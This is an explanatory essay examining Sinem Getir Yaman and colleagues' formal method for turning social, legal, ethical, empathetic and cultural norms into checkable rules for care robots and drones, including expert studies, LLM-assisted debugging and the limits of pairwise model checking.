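# The limits of Sinem Getir Yaman's formal approach to encoding ethics for autonomous systems

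## What the method does and how it differs from other machine ethics

Sinem Getir Yaman is a computer scientist at the University of York who works on formal methods, mathematical techniques for checking whether software behaves as its designers intend. She wrote her doctorate in Berlin on dependable software and later collaborated with NASA Ames, according to the University of York's *Staff Spotlight* (2025). Since 2025 she has also worked on the safety and security of advanced AI, including large language models, in a project funded by the British agency UKRI.

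Getir Yaman and her colleagues have developed a way of turning social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms into rules precise enough for a computer to check. The rules are meant for machines such as care robots and firefighting drones, whose ordinary work often raises questions of privacy, consent and harm. Engineers can find plenty of international guidelines on dignity and autonomy, but these do not specify what a robot should do when, for example, a half-dressed person asks it to open the curtains.

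The method was published in stages. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes the first stage, elicitation, which involves working with lawyers, ethicists, users and engineers to turn broad principles into rules. Getir Yaman did not co-write that paper, but several of her later co-authors did. In 2023, she and her colleagues published a short tool paper on writing rules and checking them for consistency. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents software that also checks whether a design obeys the rules. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account. It defines the rule language mathematically and tests it on a firefighting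 drone and on a robot that helps a physically impaired person get dressed.

### From a principle to a rule

Elicitation starts with a list of principles. Townsend and colleagues took theirs from the seven duties of the moral philosopher W. D. Ross, among them justice and non-maleficence (the duty not to harm), and added material from law, professional codes and cultural sources. They deliberately left the principles unranked. These principles are too abstract to program, so the participants choose a proxy for each one that the robot can detect or do. For example, the proxy for autonomy is assent, which a robot with voice recognition can register. Matching proxies to the robot's capabilities produces a first draft of the rules.

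The group then asks what each draft rule might damage. If two concerns conflict, the group decides which matters more in that setting, writes an exception, and asks the same questions about the amended rule. They stop when nobody has further concerns.

The curtain rule, written for a robot that dresses people, shows how the method adds exceptions. At first, the robot opens the curtains whenever the user tells it to, which respects the user's autonomy. But an undressed person at an open window loses their privacy, so Townsend and colleagues added an exception under which the robot refuses and explains why. Because the refusal may badly upset the user, a second exception has the robot open the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed. The group marked the first exception as a gain for privacy and a loss for autonomy and psychological health, and the second as the reverse.

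Getir Yaman and her co-authors write the result in a small formal language. A SLEEC rule has the form "when trigger then response", and its vocabulary comes from a list of the agent's capabilities. Some of these are events, which happen at an instant, such as a fall, a call for help, or a request about the curtains. Others are measures, which the agent can read at any moment, such as the room temperature or the user's level of distress. A measure's value can be a yes or no, a number, or a point on an ordered scale.

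Rules can carry several additions:

- "Within" sets a deadline for the response.
- "Otherwise" names a fallback for when the deadline passes. A drone that cannot sound its alarm within two seconds might have to fly home.
- "Unless" introduces a defeater, a clause that cancels or replaces the response when some condition on the measures holds. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026), by a separate group, uses the term "hedge clause".

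A response can also forbid an event, but only for a stated period. Lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists helped design this syntax. They strongly preferred it to the if-then-else of ordinary programming, mainly because a rule with several defeaters stays readable in it.

In this language the curtain rule begins `when CurtainOpenRqt then CurtainsOpened within 60 seconds`. Its first defeater applies if the user is underdressed, and replaces the response with a refusal within 30 seconds. The second applies if the user's distress is above medium, and restores the original response, again with 60 seconds to carry it out. More than one defeater can be true at the same time. In that case the outermost one wins, meaning the one written last, as Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, explain.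 That fixes the outcome for every combination of the two measures:

| | Distress at medium or below | Distress above medium |
|---|---|---|
| **User adequately dressed** | Open within 60 seconds | Open within 60 seconds |
| **User underdressed** | Refuse within 30 seconds | Open within 60 seconds |

Privacy takes priority in one of the four cells. In the top right cell, the second defeater applies but there is no refusal to override, so the robot does what it would have done anyway.

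### From a rule to a verified model

A rule in this form is still only text. To analyse it, the software translates it into tock-CSP, a mathematical language for interacting processes in which a special event, tock, marks the passing of one unit of time. In the group's tool one tock is one second. Each rule becomes a process that waits for its trigger, monitors the response and then goes back to waiting. For the curtain rule the monitoring part comes out like this, in simplified notation:

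```
read both measures before any tock occurs; then
  if distress > medium      CurtainsOpened, at most 60 tocks
  else if underdressed      RefuseRequest,  at most 30 tocks
  else                      CurtainsOpened, at most 60 tocks
```

The translation reverses the order of the defeaters. The process first tests the exception that the experts wrote last, so the outermost defeater takes precedence. Before a request arrives, the rule restricts nothing, and the curtains may open or stay shut. After the robot refuses a request, the process returns to its waiting state, and the rule again restricts nothing until somebody makes another request.

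Getir Yaman and colleagues argue that they needed one formalism both for testing whether the rules are consistent with one another and for model-checking an agent against them. They chose tock-CSP over more familiar logics because it readily supports both. First-order logic, they say, would have allowed only the consistency test, and temporal logic only the model checking.

The method first uses FDR, a model checker, to compare the rules in pairs. A model checker is a program that searches all behaviours of a finite model. FDR checks for conflicts, where an agent could not obey both rules, and for redundancies, where one rule adds no restriction beyond what the other imposes. The experts who wrote the rules see the results and decide what to change. They may need several rounds to remove all the conflicts and redundancies.

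The second job also needs a model of the agent. Engineers usually draw one in RoboChart, a diagram language for robot control software that uses boxes for the robot's states and arrows for the moves between them. A tool then translates the diagram into tock-CSP. An engineer who knows tock-CSP can also write the model by hand. Either way, the rules and the model are then in the same mathematical language, so FDR can compare them.

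FDR then checks for conformance, which means that the rule must allow every behaviour of the agent's model. The definition uses traces, which record the events in a run in the order they happen. Once events that do not appear in the rule are removed, every trace of the model must match some trace of the rule's own process, with the same readings on the measures. The comparison includes tocks, so a correct response that comes too late is a violation. The agent may also do things that the rule does not cover.

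Measures needed special treatment because a rule that depends on the temperature does not require the robot to carry a thermometer, since the robot might get the reading elsewhere. Calinescu and colleagues point out that standard notions of conformance cannot distinguish the capabilities an agent uses for its mission from those it uses to perceive its surroundings. Getir Yaman and her co-authors devised a version that makes this distinction.

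One of the drone's rules forbids it to fly home for five minutes after it sounds its alarm, because its human operators may be standing at the home base. FDR searched a simple RoboChart model of the drone and found a trace that breaks this rule. The drone starts its camera, detects a person nearby and sounds the alarm. One tock later its battery becomes critical, and it goes home. The rule covers only the alarm and the return, and no trace of the rule's process allows the return so soon after the alarm. An engineer can use such a counterexample to see which sequence of events to design out, or can go back to the experts and ask whether the rule is too strict.

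### Requirements on behaviour, and robots that reason

In this process, people do the moral thinking beforehand, and the machine never deliberates about right and wrong. The norms enter as requirements on its behaviour, just as requirements for speed or reliability do. Townsend and colleagues write for agents that "fall short of the ideal of being full ethical agents". They want humans to derive the rules, and they do not expect anyone to build empathy into a robot. They also doubt that handing hard moral questions to a machine would resolve them, since people would then argue about the machine's legitimacy. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* notes that the rules govern how a system responds to particular conditions and do not change its overall objectives.

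Much of machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines act acceptably, instead puts the ethical choice inside the robot. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, worked with a consequence engine, a component that Winfield and others had built earlier. Before the robot moves, the engine simulates each available action and scores what would happen to everyone involved. In the standard example, a person is walking towards a hole. Each party's outcome scores 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. If every action leaves the person equally safe, the robot picks from the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action with the least bad outcome for the person, even when that means colliding with them.

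Winfield's group had tried the idea on small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for humans. The rescuer always diverted a single "human" from the hole. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. A later version ran on Nao robots. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how this version evaluated only a sample of the possible actions, whereas the first had evaluated them all.

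Dennis and her co-authors wanted proof to go with the trials, so they rebuilt the scenario on a five-by-five grid and ran a model checker on it. They could not prove that nobody ever fell into the hole, because it sometimes lay between the robot and the person. They did prove that if the robot believed a person was in danger and believed it had a safe path to them, that person did not end up in the hole.

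Bremner, Dennis and colleagues extended this approach in 2019 in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*. They placed a separate ethical layer on top of the robot's normal controller. The layer simulates the likely results of actions and can propose its own, whereas earlier ethical layers could only veto the controller's proposals. It also keeps a log so that people can inspect its reasoning afterwards. They tested it with Asimov's laws of robotics, which they chose because the laws are familiar and simple, without defending them as good ethics. Following the philosopher James Moor, they call such a robot an explicit ethical agent, meaning that it represents ethics explicitly and chooses its actions on that basis. Their proofs cover how the robot chooses. They write that in an unpredictable world nobody can show that an agent always does the right thing, but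 one can show that "its actions are taken for the right reasons".

A consequence engine asked to open the curtains would simulate opening them and refusing to, estimate the harm to the user's privacy and state of mind in each case, and choose the option with less total harm. People still have to set the scores and decide whose welfare comes first, but the robot does the weighing when the request is made. With a SLEEC rule, people do the weighing before the robot is deployed, and the robot only reads two values and looks up the answer. A lawyer who thinks the answer is wrong can point to the clause that produced it. However, a consequence engine can respond to a situation that nobody wrote a clause for, as long as its simulation covers it.

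Other work starts with the individual user. In 2022 Alfieri and colleagues described a personalised tool that relies on data about the user's own moral choices. Such a system infers the norms of one person. SLEEC rules instead come out of discussion among people from several professions, who have to state each norm explicitly enough for the others to object to it.

Getir Yaman and colleagues describe all this research as complementary to their own. They claim to add a dedicated notation for norms, a check on the rules themselves before anyone verifies an agent, and support for exceptions and deadlines. It is plausible that the approaches are complementary, because an engineer could put a consequence engine inside a robot and SLEEC rules around it, and the two would serve different purposes. However, Getir Yaman and colleagues do not try the combination in the 2025 paper, so no experiment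 yet shows that the two fit together.

If every step of the method succeeds, the developers have shown that the rule set is consistent, meaning that FDR found no pair of rules that an agent could not obey together. They have also shown that the model of the agent conforms to each rule whose events it contains, with the right responses within the deadlines. These results cover every behaviour of the finite models that FDR searched, which no number of trial runs could do.

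## Studies with experts: human judgement, vague norms and cultural variation

FDR can only check rules that people have written, so the method depends on how well lawyers, ethicists and others write them. Getir Yaman and colleagues tested this with five experts, whose backgrounds were psychology and ethics, law and ethics, ethics alone, moral psychology and law, and engineering. The experts wrote rules for the firefighting drone and the dressing robot, first separately and then in joint sessions where they could negotiate. The researchers encouraged them to imagine capabilities that the machines lacked, to see how wide a range of norms the language could express.

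### What the checks found in the experts' rules

The researchers added some rules of their own, partly to cover more features of the language. Then the tool compared the rules in pairs.

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from the experts | 13 | 14 |
| Rules from the researchers | 4 | 7 |
| Conflicts found | 8 | 3 |
| Redundancies found | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after revision | 9 | 16 |

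The experts spent about two hours going through the results. For each pair of rules, the researchers asked them whether they understood the problem and whether they wanted to delete a rule, change it, merge it with another or leave it alone. The experts agreed that every conflict and redundancy the tool reported was genuine. They and the researchers also searched the rules by hand for faults the tool might have missed, but the researchers do not report what they found.

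Most of the faults had ordinary causes. The modelled drone can do only a few things, so the experts wrote similar rules for it, and most of the redundancies disappeared once they removed five rules. The robot's conflicts arose because different experts had written the same rule but named the capabilities differently. They kept one version and deleted the other. For the drone, they also had to make names consistent, delete two rules and split another. The number of faults is therefore a poor measure of how far the five experts disagreed about ethics.

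*Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso and colleagues, 2024), which Getir Yaman co-wrote, reports a small experiment suggesting that people miss many such faults when they work by hand. A lawyer and a doctor followed the elicitation steps for a robot that helps people with dementia, then checked their own rules. Their 57 rules still contained 24 conflicts and 12 redundancies. A philosopher and a psychologist, working without guidance on an app for lung patients, wrote only 19 rules, which had no conflicts but covered fewer of the app's capabilities.

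The two pairs then swapped systems and added automated checks to the elicitation steps. They finished with 28 rules for the app and 26 for the robot, with no remaining faults, but took at least twice as long as with guided elicitation alone. All four participants were co-authors of the paper, and neither pair worked on the same system twice, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the checks from differences between the people and the systems. It does show that a rule set can be free of conflicts simply because its authors left a lot out.

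### Fitting norms into the language

The five experts in the 2025 study found the language intuitive, but they had to change some of their rules to fit it. The language does not allow open-ended prohibitions, because they would permanently disable one of the agent's capabilities. A time limit suits the drone's ban on flying home after an alarm, but it suits other norms less well. If a bystander refuses to be filmed, for example, any time limit on the filming ban is arbitrary.

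The experts also could not join two actions in one response. One of their drone rules works around this by requiring a single event called `InformBystanderAndSprayWater`. The grammar allows this name, but the checker, FDR, treats every name as an independent symbol, so it would report no conflict with another rule that forbade `SprayWater`.

The curtain rule lost some detail for the same reason. In the English version, the robot refuses to open the curtains and explains why, but the formal version has only `RefuseRequest`. An engineer has to decide whether that event includes an explanation. A separate group at the Gran Sasso Science Institute in Italy translated the English rule into classical logic and kept the refusal and the explanation as two obligations joined by "and" (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024, *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*). Their version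 has no deadlines, but it shows that the restriction doesn't come from logic itself.

Finally, the experts had to replace phrases such as "in a few minutes" with explicit times. This is often an improvement, because two people who agree on "a few minutes" may not notice that they have different limits in mind until one of them has to write down a number.

A threshold can also hide disagreement about what counts as "distressed". The English curtain rule makes its second exception for a user who is "highly distressed", which the formal rule expresses as `userDistressed > medium` on an ordered scale. This threshold determines when distress outweighs privacy, but the rule does not define "medium". Getir Yaman and colleagues suggest that a robot might infer distress from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. Somebody then has to decide how distressed a person with a racing pulse and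 a calm voice is. A person who rarely shows emotion could be very upset and still register as "medium", and the robot would then refuse their request.

Whoever designs the measure makes that decision, possibly long after the experts have given their input. FDR takes the value as given. The experts may all have approved the rule while having quite different ideas of who would fall on the wrong side of the threshold.

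### Meanings that people must settle first

Troquard and colleagues show that even "unless" needs interpretation. They argue that "the robot should open the curtains unless the user is undressed" only suggests that the robot must not open them when the user is undressed. They compare it with "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome". A speaker can add, without contradiction, that Ana may still attend remotely if she is in Rome, so the original sentence covers only the case where she is not in Rome.

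In their notation, "A unless B" means `not B → A`, and nothing follows when B is true. To say what should happen in that case, the writer has to add "in which case C", which gives:

```
(not B → A) and (B → C)
```

Similarly, in Getir Yaman's language, a defeater with no response of its own switches the rule off without replacing it. If a lawyer writes a bare "unless" and means it as a ban, the formal rule will permit what the lawyer wanted to forbid. FDR cannot detect this mistake, because the rule is clear and may be consistent with all the others.

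The English curtain rule also uses "tells" to mean both "asks", when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, and "says", when the robot tells the user why it will not. Troquard and colleagues' software does not prevent or catch such ambiguities. They leave it to the rules' writers to avoid them and to the engineer who formalises the rules to catch any that remain.

Slips of this kind occur in published work. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, a paper that Getir Yaman co-wrote, describe a care robot whose user refuses to take a medicine. They write the rules in English and then in the SLEEC language, and the two versions differ:

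- If the medicine is critical but its urgency is only moderate or low, the English rule has the robot stand off for two hours before giving the medicine and calling support. The formal rule has it do both *within* two hours, so it may act at once.
- The formal exception applies only when urgency is below medium. At medium urgency the robot has to act within one minute, which the English reserves for high urgency.
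- If the medicine is not critical, the English rule forbids the robot to give it. The formal rule only makes the robot count the refusal.

The differences matter to a person who has just said no, but they do not make the formal rules inconsistent. A search for conflicts and redundancies would not reveal them, so someone has to find them by comparing the two versions.

Authors can also make errors when they translate back into English. The 2025 journal paper describes the dressing robot's design as refusing to open the curtains if the user is highly distressed. The rule requires the opposite, and a check with FDR showed that the design obeys the rule. The English description is probably wrong, and a lawyer or carer who relied on it would misunderstand what the robot does.

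### Language models as assistants

The five experts asked for better explanations of what caused each conflict. FDR reports a counterexample as a bare list of events, measure readings and tocks, which is hard to read without training. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes SLEEC-LLM, a program that passes the counterexample, the rules and a description of the system to a large language model. The model returns a scenario in plain English, an explanation of the error and two suggested repairs.

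They tried it on two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology. Each task had a 25-minute limit and contained four rules with planted faults. One group began with a home-care robot and the other with a forest-monitoring drone, and both had the language model's help. The groups then swapped case studies and worked without the model.

| | By hand | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
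| **Care robot** | 2 of 4 rules resolved when time ran out, 6 rounds | 4 of 4 in 12.5 minutes, 4 rounds |
| **Forest drone** | 2 of 4 rules resolved when time ran out, 8 rounds | 4 of 4 in 25 minutes, 6 rounds |

Kleijwegt and colleagues report that the language model reduced both the average time and the average number of rounds per corrected error by 63%. The total number of rounds fell only from 14 to 10, but the groups corrected twice as many errors with the model's help, so the average fell from 3.5 rounds per error to 1.25. Both counts show an improvement with the language model, but it looks much larger when measured per error.

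Each cell in the table records a single attempt by a single group. Because both groups had the model's help first, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the help from the effect of task order. Practice on the first task should have made the second easier, so the results would understate the benefit of the help. Tiredness, or the sudden loss of help, would have made the second task harder, so the results would overstate it. The researchers also counted a fault as resolved when the rules passed the check, without measuring whether the repaired rules still expressed what the experts wanted. A group could therefore have resolved a conflict quickly by deleting an important rule. The participants found the explanations helpful, but some of the suggested rules had syntax errors.

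A year earlier, Feng and colleagues had used a language model to identify how the names of capabilities relate to one another. In their example, one rule tells a device to mute its notifications when the battery is low, and another tells it to send the user a warning. The device cannot do both at once, but a checker that treats the names as unrelated symbols misses the conflict. GPT-4 proposed relations between names, such as "these two events contradict each other" or "this event always happens before that one". A filter then removed proposals that were logically inconsistent with one another, and an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist voted on the rest.

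Across nine existing case studies, the model proposed 103 relations, and a majority of the four reviewers accepted 53. Adding these to the rules exposed six new conflicts and seven new redundancies, all of which the reviewers considered relevant. Earlier checks had missed them because the software had no information about what the words meant.

The reviewers were again co-authors, although the team kept them separate from the people who developed the technique. They rejected almost half of the proposals, including 19 of 25 for a self-driving car. Current models would probably do better than GPT-4, but some relations depend on local facts that someone would still have to give them. For example, the reviewers accepted that "meeting a user" and "meeting a patient" were the same event for DAISY, a hospital triage robot, because its only users are patients.

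### Culture, and whose norms the rules express

One of DAISY's rules forbids the robot to examine a patient of a certain religion unless the patient directs otherwise or there is a medical emergency. The rule represents religion as a yes-or-no measure called `patientXReligion`. People of the same faith differ in what they want from a medical examination, but outside emergencies the rule treats them alike unless a patient directs otherwise. That exception allows for individual choice, but it puts the burden of speaking up on someone who has just arrived in an emergency department.

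The experts in the 2025 study wrote a comparable rule for the dressing robot. When dressing begins, if the user has a certain dress preference and gender, the robot dresses them in a certain item of clothing. The user's advice or a medical emergency overrides this, and the robot informs the user if it cannot find the item. Getir Yaman and colleagues label the rule "cultural" and "ethical", and say its purpose is to respect cultural norms and values. They did not verify the robot against it, because the rule refers to capabilities that the modelled robot lacks. Only two of the drone's nine final rules and five of the robot's 16 were relevant to the models.

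The curtain rule was checked, and the robot's model passed. The authors label that rule "cultural" too, since it concerns privacy and cultural sensitivity, but it is much easier to formalise than the other one. Cultures differ on what counts as underdressed, but the rule leaves that to a yes-or-no measure, just as it leaves "distressed" to a scale.

The dress rule depends on culture, but it doesn't specify which clothes go with which gender. Its measures are called `dressPreferenceTypeA` and `genderTypeB`, and somebody would have to decide what they stand for. People within a single family can disagree about that. The authors set the rule aside for a practical reason, and nothing suggests they were avoiding controversy. Still, the study did not test the method on a norm whose content people seriously dispute.

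It is also unclear whose norms the five experts represent. The paper gives their disciplines but not their nationality, religion or age, and does not identify any of them as a firefighter, a carer or a person who needs help getting dressed. When Townsend and colleagues illustrated the elicitation process in 2022 with the norm of dignity in adult care, they took its social, legal, ethical and empathetic principles from British regulations and organisations. They also included a cultural principle, that carers should help people maintain a religiously mandated way of life, for example by helping them put on religious vestments. But applying a principle like that requires somebody who can say what a particular religion requires and where its members disagree.

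Getir Yaman and colleagues plan further studies with more experts, but adding experts will not help much if the new ones resemble the old. The group has involved users in other work. Calinescu and colleagues report that potential users and their caretakers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona helped to choose the tasks for a home-care robot called ALMI, so involving such people is clearly practicable. Nobody has tested whether they would have written the same rules as the experts.

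### Ways of settling disagreement

Getir Yaman's collaborators do not claim that their process produces agreement. Townsend and colleagues wrote in 2022 that applying a principle "always involves judgement", that continued dialogue can expose deeper disagreement, and that people may have to live with some moral conflicts. They value dialogue because it makes the resulting rules legitimate, even when it does not settle the argument. That is a reasonable defence, but it makes the choice of participants more important, because a discussion does little to make a rule legitimate to people who had no part in it.

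The medication paper offers a more structured way to decide, using a decision ladder. This is a diagram from the psychology of work that traces a decision from the first alert, up through a choice between goals, and down to the action. In the example, the robot reminds the user to take a medicine and the user refuses. The ladder then leads to preventing harm if the medicine is critical, and to respecting the user's autonomy if it is not. Townsend and colleagues want doctors, nurses, carers and patients to set those priorities in advance.

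They also recommend the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will occupy. A carer would then have to consider the rule as if she might be the patient. They cite experiments in which people who chose this way were more likely to favour the worst off.

The paper shows how to record a choice between two norms, but the case is hypothetical, and the authors leave consulting stakeholders to later research. They explicitly decline to say whether any particular choice is right, and they acknowledge that the ranking could be wrong where the harm is minor and the intrusion on the user's autonomy is grave. Although the title refers to interaction between humans and agents, the user has little part in resolving the conflict, since the user's refusal only starts a process whose outcome depends on priorities that other people may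 have set.

Calinescu and colleagues, writing without Getir Yaman in March 2026, list value conflict among the open problems. Stakeholders may interpret a value so differently that they cannot agree on requirements. They also lack a common language, so non-technical participants ask for things that engineers cannot build, and engineers overlook nuances that matter to everyone else. Calinescu and colleagues call for deliberative methods for negotiating an agreed ranking of values, and for formal criteria for deciding when a rule set is sufficient. At present, elicitation stops when nobody in the group has further concerns, so a small or like-minded group can finish sooner than a varied one. If stakeholders cannot agree, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the project, and they consider that a good outcome.

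Jones, Wray and Laird (2026) argue in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints* that agents need to construct, evaluate and justify possible courses of action themselves, using knowledge of the situation that their training may not have supplied. Such an agent could notice that a particular patient has a good reason for refusing a particular pill. But the people affected could no longer read the agent's decision in advance and object to it.

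## What the automatic checks establish and miss: incomplete rule sets and computing time

FDR compares rules in pairs using exact definitions of conflict and redundancy. A developer needs to know these definitions to judge how much assurance a report gives when it finds neither.

### Conflict and redundancy

FDR looks for a conflict by running the processes of two rules side by side. An event that appears in both rules can happen only when both processes allow it, and a third process ensures that the two rules read the same values for the measures. Getir Yaman and colleagues count the rules as free of conflict if, after every possible history of the combined process, some event other than the passing of time can still happen.

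Two rules for their drone fail this test. One requires the drone to fly home within a minute if its battery becomes critical while the temperature is below 25°C. The other is the five-minute ban on flying home after an alarm. FDR found a history in which the battery becomes critical at 20°C, the drone sounds the alarm 13 seconds later, and another 47 seconds pass. The minute is now up, so the battery rule lets no more time pass and allows no action except flying home, which the alarm rule forbids.

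Rules without deadlines can also fail in a different way: time keeps passing, but no other event can ever happen. In another example, the drone's battery becomes critical while a person is nearby. One rule then requires the drone to fly home, and another requires it to sound its alarm. Read as ordinary English, the rules allow the drone to do both. But while each process waits for its own response, it blocks the other events that its rule mentions. Both rules mention both events, so each process blocks the response the other is waiting for, and FDR reports a conflict.

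Under the definition used by another tool, LEGOS-SLEEC, these two rules would not conflict. Because of such differences, *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) does not compare the numbers of faults that the two tools find. Getir Yaman also co-wrote that paper.

A rule is redundant if it allows every history that another rule allows. For example, one drone rule requires an alarm within two seconds when the camera starts near a person. A second version of the rule with no deadline adds nothing. Checking for redundancy takes more computing time than checking for conflicts. To find a conflict, FDR builds one combined process and looks for dead ends, for which it has very efficient algorithms. To find a redundancy, it has to follow two processes and confirm that one can match everything the other does.

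### How long the checks take

Getir Yaman and colleagues timed both checks on rules for the dressing robot. They assembled sets of 5, 10, 15 and 21 rules, then made copies of each set with every deadline two, four and eight times as long. FDR can skip any pair of rules that have no events in common, which removes most of the work:

| Rules in the set | Possible pairs | Pairs to check |
|---|---|---|
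| 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 12 |
| 15 | 105 | 32 |
| 21 | 210 | 49 |

The number of pairs rises almost tenfold as the number of rules rises about fourfold, so the researchers understate this growth when they describe it as only slightly faster than linear. They also chose the smaller sets to contain as many overlapping pairs as possible, which makes the growth look slower than it would with rules picked at random.

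The checks ran on a large server with a six-hour limit. The time for conflict checking grew roughly in proportion to the number of pairs, while redundancy checking time grew exponentially. Redundancy checking took between 2 and 20 times as long as conflict checking on the same rules.

| Deadlines | Longest time for both checks on any one set |
|---|---|
| As the experts wrote them | 38 minutes |
| Twice as long | 1 hour 32 minutes |
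| Four times as long | 5 hours 19 minutes |
| Eight times as long | 41 minutes, leaving out the 49-pair set |

With the longest deadlines, the redundancy check on the 49-pair set did not finish within six hours.

The researchers attribute the exponential growth in checking time to pairs with more measures and deadlines, most of which appear only in the largest set. The number of pairs alone cannot explain it. FDR checks each pair separately, so if pairs were equally difficult, time should grow in proportion to their number. A few difficult pairs can therefore affect checking time more than the total number of rules does.

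These pairs are difficult because any measure can change at every tock. If two rules depend on one yes-or-no measure and a temperature with 36 possible values, the measures have 72 possible combinations, and FDR has to allow for all of them each time the clock advances. A longer deadline adds more tocks, and each one adds more states to search.

FDR also needs a finite range for each numerical measure. The paper's example is 0 to 35, but one of its drone rules has an exception for temperatures above 35. With that range, FDR would never reach the exception. A range narrowed to save time still has to include values on both sides of every threshold in the rules.

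Getir Yaman and colleagues consider these times acceptable for work done during development. They expect an agent to need tens of rules, not hundreds, and the nine rule sets that Feng and colleagues later analysed had between 15 and 39. They add that many computers could check different pairs at the same time. This would shorten the whole job, but it would not speed up a single pair that takes six hours.

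The group also suggests using coarser time units. One tock could stand for the longest period that divides evenly into every deadline in a pair of rules. The curtain rule's deadlines of 30 and 60 seconds would then last one and two tocks. The group has not implemented this and concedes that it cannot remove the problem, because the longest deadline may still be many times the common unit. The drone's two-second alarm deadline and its five-minute ban on flying home have a common unit of two seconds, so the ban would still last 150 tocks. One of the experts' drone rules requires an efficiency test within 24 hours of a full charge. If FDR had to compare that rule with one that has a two-second deadline, the 24 hours would last 43,200 tocks.

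### Faults that pairs do not reveal

Suppose a robot has three rules for what to do when its user falls:

- Call for help or sound the alarm.
- Do not call for help.
- Do not sound the alarm.

Suppose a robot must either call or sound the alarm, but a second rule bans calling and a third bans sounding the alarm. The robot can obey any two of these rules. If it must act and only one action is banned, it can take the other. If both actions are banned but it has no duty to act, it can comply by doing nothing. It cannot obey all three rules, and a program that only compares them in pairs will not detect the conflict.

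The SLEEC language has no "or" between responses, so nobody could write exactly these rules in it. But SLEEC rules can still combine in ways that checking two at a time would miss. Feng and colleagues give an example with three rules. The first requires a robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. The second requires it to give a signal when it receives the request, with the same exception. The third requires it to open the curtains within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together make the first redundant, but neither does so alone.

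Getir Yaman and colleagues checked rules in pairs because small checks keep the model checking feasible, and because the experts in their study said that dealing with a large set of rules all at once could be overwhelming. As a result, a report that finds no problems rules out only problems between two rules.

### The ALMI robot

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate both kinds of analysis with rules for ALMI, the home-care robot. If the smoke detector goes off, ALMI has to call emergency support within two minutes. If it finds a person on the floor, it has to call within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case it must not call for four minutes.

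If the user falls at minute 0 and does not agree to a call, the robot may not call before minute 4. If the smoke detector then goes off at minute 1, the robot has to call by minute 3. It cannot obey both rules, and FDR finds the conflict by comparing them. If the smoke detector went off at minute 3 instead, the robot could wait for the ban to end and call before minute 5.

Calinescu and colleagues suggest reducing the ban to one minute. This removes the conflict, because the smoke rule always leaves the robot two minutes to call. But the shorter ban also applies when there is no fire, so a person who has fallen and refused help is now guaranteed one minute without a call instead of four. An exception for smoke would have kept the four minutes, although the robot would then need a measure for whether the smoke detector was sounding.

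A worse fault in the fall rule, unrelated to smoke, is that it forbids the robot to call for help when the person is unconscious, because an unconscious person cannot assent. Calinescu and colleagues conclude that the robot can never call emergency services for an unresponsive person on the floor. Strictly, the ban ends after four minutes, but nothing requires the robot to call after that.

In the revised version, the ban applies only if the user is responsive and does not assent. The robot therefore needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and detecting whether anyone replies. Comparing the rules with each other would not have exposed this fault, because the fall rule contradicts the robot's purpose rather than another rule.

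### Testing rules against concerns and purposes

LEGOS-SLEEC can test for this kind of fault. It translates the rule set into first-order logic and passes it to a solver, a program that searches for a history satisfying all the formulas. The people who write the rules can add concerns, which describe behaviour they want to exclude, and purposes, which describe behaviour that must remain possible. For each concern or purpose, the solver searches for a history that obeys every rule and contains the behaviour. The rule set is insufficient if the solver finds such a history for a concern, and over-restrictive if it finds none for a purpose.

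For example, Feng and colleagues suppose that a robot should stay with a fallen user for at least 30 minutes. One rule requires it to call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another requires it to leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. The two rules are consistent, but together they require the robot to leave within 25 minutes of the fall, so the rule set is over-restrictive.

The curtain rule would fail a test for insufficiency if somebody listed the concern "the curtains open while the user is underdressed". The solver could return a history in which the user is highly distressed, a case the experts deliberately allowed. It could also return one in which the robot opens the curtains without being asked, which the rule does not forbid either. The experts would have to decide which of these histories matter.

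The test for over-restrictiveness is easy to pass because it requires only one suitable history. ALMI's original rules would satisfy the purpose "the robot can call emergency support after a fall", since the robot can call when a conscious user assents. The solver can expose the fault only if the purpose specifies a fall without assent, so somebody has to think of the unconscious user first.

In their work on language models, Feng and colleagues explain that people should resolve conflicts between rules before testing for insufficiency or over-restrictiveness. If two rules conflict in some situation, no history can obey both there, so the solver leaves that situation out of the later tests.

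To evaluate the tool, an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers wrote 233 rules for nine systems, including a self-driving car, a factory robot and ALMI. They reviewed the rules by hand before running the tool, so any faults it found were ones they had missed.

| Fault | Genuine | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20 | 0 |
| Redundancy | 8 | 0 |
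| Over-restrictiveness | 2 | 0 |
| Insufficiency | 38 | 6 |

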